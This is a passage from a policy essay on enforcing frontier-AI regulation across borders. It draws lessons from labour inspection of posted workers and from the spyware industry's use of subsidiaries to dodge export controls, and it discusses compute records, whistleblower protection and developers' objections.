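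SB 1047 did address a related tactic, chain liability in reverse, in which a developer uses its terms of service to pass liability down to its customers. The bill would have voided such clauses when the developer demanded them in exchange for access to its products.

### Records, inspectors and people who know

Labour inspectors in German meat plants could prove little until the plants had to keep reliable records of working time. Records of computing use could help AI regulators in the same way, because a regulator could check what a developer declares against its host's invoices.

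If an AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 chips running for a little over three months. If a developer reports half that computation but its host billed it for the full amount, an inspector has reason to ask why. The difference may be innocent, since developers also use chips for experiments. Such records help inspectors decide where to look, as the Belgian register of posted workers did at the port of Antwerp.

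Ball and Ramakrishnan are sceptical about auditing computation. They ask whether a failed run that restarts halfway should count twice, and whether to include the computation used to produce artificial training data. The Commission's guidelines answer some of these questions for the EU, but another country may answer them differently, so a model could be over the threshold in one place but not in another. Spending is easier to audit than operations, which favours their approach.

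Regulators jointly investigating an AI group could copy the simultaneous visits in the Antwerp case by sending questions to the training company, the host and the reseller at once, before the group could agree on one account. But the AI Office cannot search an office in San Francisco without American help, and the federal government currently seems more likely to object than to take part. California's attorney general might be more willing to help.

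Staffing looks less inadequate than in labour inspection, since the AI Office's 36 evaluators would provide three or four people for each of ten large developers. But this ratio overstates the AI Office's capacity, because an evaluator faces a company with thousands of engineers who know the model better. Yew and colleagues recommend independent assessors, who would spread the work but whose firms would depend on developers for their fees.

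Labour inspectors learned most from workers. The counterparts in an AI group are its safety researchers, whom the group may employ through a company that did not train the model. SB 1047 handled this well. It would have protected people who worked for a developer's contractors and subcontractors, and let them use the developer's anonymous reporting channel. Other legislators could easily copy that provision and explicitly cover affiliates' workers too.

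### What spyware companies did

Governments have tried to control exports of spyware, software that secretly reads people's phones. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on exports of sensitive technology, added spyware to their list of controlled items. Some countries never joined, and others enforced the rules loosely.

The Atlantic Council, a think tank, mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2024 and found that vendors systematically set up subsidiaries in other countries to get round export controls (*Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*, 2026). The Israeli vendor QuaDream, for example, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers. Founders and staff also tended to reappear at new companies when the old ones attracted attention.

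The Atlantic Council sees the same pattern in AI. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, although the Pentagon lists all three parents as having likely links to the Chinese military. The sales were legal because the restrictions did not extend to subsidiaries. The subsidiaries belonged to the customers rather than the AI developers, so the case is weak evidence of whether developers would use their own subsidiaries to escape safety rules.

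Spyware vendors are also a poor match for the largest developers. They are small, need few computers, and have customers who value secrecy. They look more like the nudify services or the smaller companies that will one day be able to build dangerous models cheaply.

The Atlantic Council recommends regulating subsidiaries, resellers and investors as one market, and tracking key people as well as company names. Labour evidence supports tracking people. In the French food-plant fraud, the owner of the Polish company soon opened another with a similar name. A register of directors who have closed a company to escape a penalty would be simple to keep, but it would need a court or an appeal process because an error could end someone's career.

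### Where the comparison fails

Posted workers are in the host state, so an inspector can visit the site, count them and ask where they live. An AI model may run on servers in a third country, and people in the host state may have seen only its answers. This weakens inspection more than it weakens market rules, because the customers are still in the host state.

EU countries also share a court and a legislature, so the Court of Justice's interpretation in AFMB bound Cyprus as well as the Netherlands. No court can impose a single definition of "developer" on California, China and the EU. The EU can act as a single host state for its 27 members, but it cannot make an American state hand over records.

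The lack of shared law between the EU and the United States helps in one respect, because no equivalent of the A1 certificate binds the EU to an American regulator's view of a model.

A regulator of frontier AI also has fewer companies to watch than labour inspectors, who must keep track of many small firms that come and go. It can know every large developer by name, though the number may grow as more companies learn to build capable models cheaply. But a country that depends on five or ten AI companies will hesitate to ban one of them, whereas a contractor can replace a dishonest subcontractor within weeks.

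The biggest difference between the labour and AI cases is the harm involved. An employer can repay missing wages even years late, but no payment could undo the harm to victims of an engineered epidemic. Remedies that apply after the harm is done, such as joint liability, therefore deserve less weight for AI than they get in labour law, and checks before a release deserve more.

### Objections

Developers may object that a country overreaches when it regulates companies on the other side of the world. The objection is easy to answer when the rules are based on sales, since a foreign manufacturer of heart valves must also meet EU standards and appoint a representative before selling in the EU. It is stronger against a law like California's, which could apply to a model that a Canadian company trained in Canada. A government can partly answer the objection by using a control test only to decide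 who is responsible for a model it already has grounds to regulate.

The US government might treat European enforcement as an attack on American business. It would be in a weak position to object to the EU looking past a subsidiary to its parent, because its own chip controls do the same with Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese companies. But the EU could still come under pressure to suspend its AI rules, as the US suspended its own rule on affiliates during a trade truce.

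The two sides could also give a developer contradictory orders. The AI Office can ask for a model's weights, but an American export rule might forbid sending them. Such a conflict is plausible, since in June 2026 Anthropic briefly suspended access to its Fable and Mythos models to comply with an order from the US Commerce Department, according to the Atlantic Council. An inspection on the developer's premises would avoid sending the weights abroad, if American officials allowed it.

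A developer that must set up a local company, pay a deposit and undergo an inspection may decide not to sell in a country at all, leaving people there without access to its models. On the figures used earlier, however, Larkfield would lose far more by leaving the EU than by complying.

A small country has less to bargain with. On the same assumptions, Larkfield would leave any country where its revenue was less than about $9.1 million a year. Most of the cost there is the fixed $2.5 million for tests and reports, so the obvious remedy is to let developers submit tests they have already done for another regulator.

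The A1 certificate is a poor model for relying on another country's regulator, because host states could not check the facts behind it. A small country could instead accept the EU's test results as evidence but keep the right to question them, and refuse them if the EU regulator did not reply within a fixed time.
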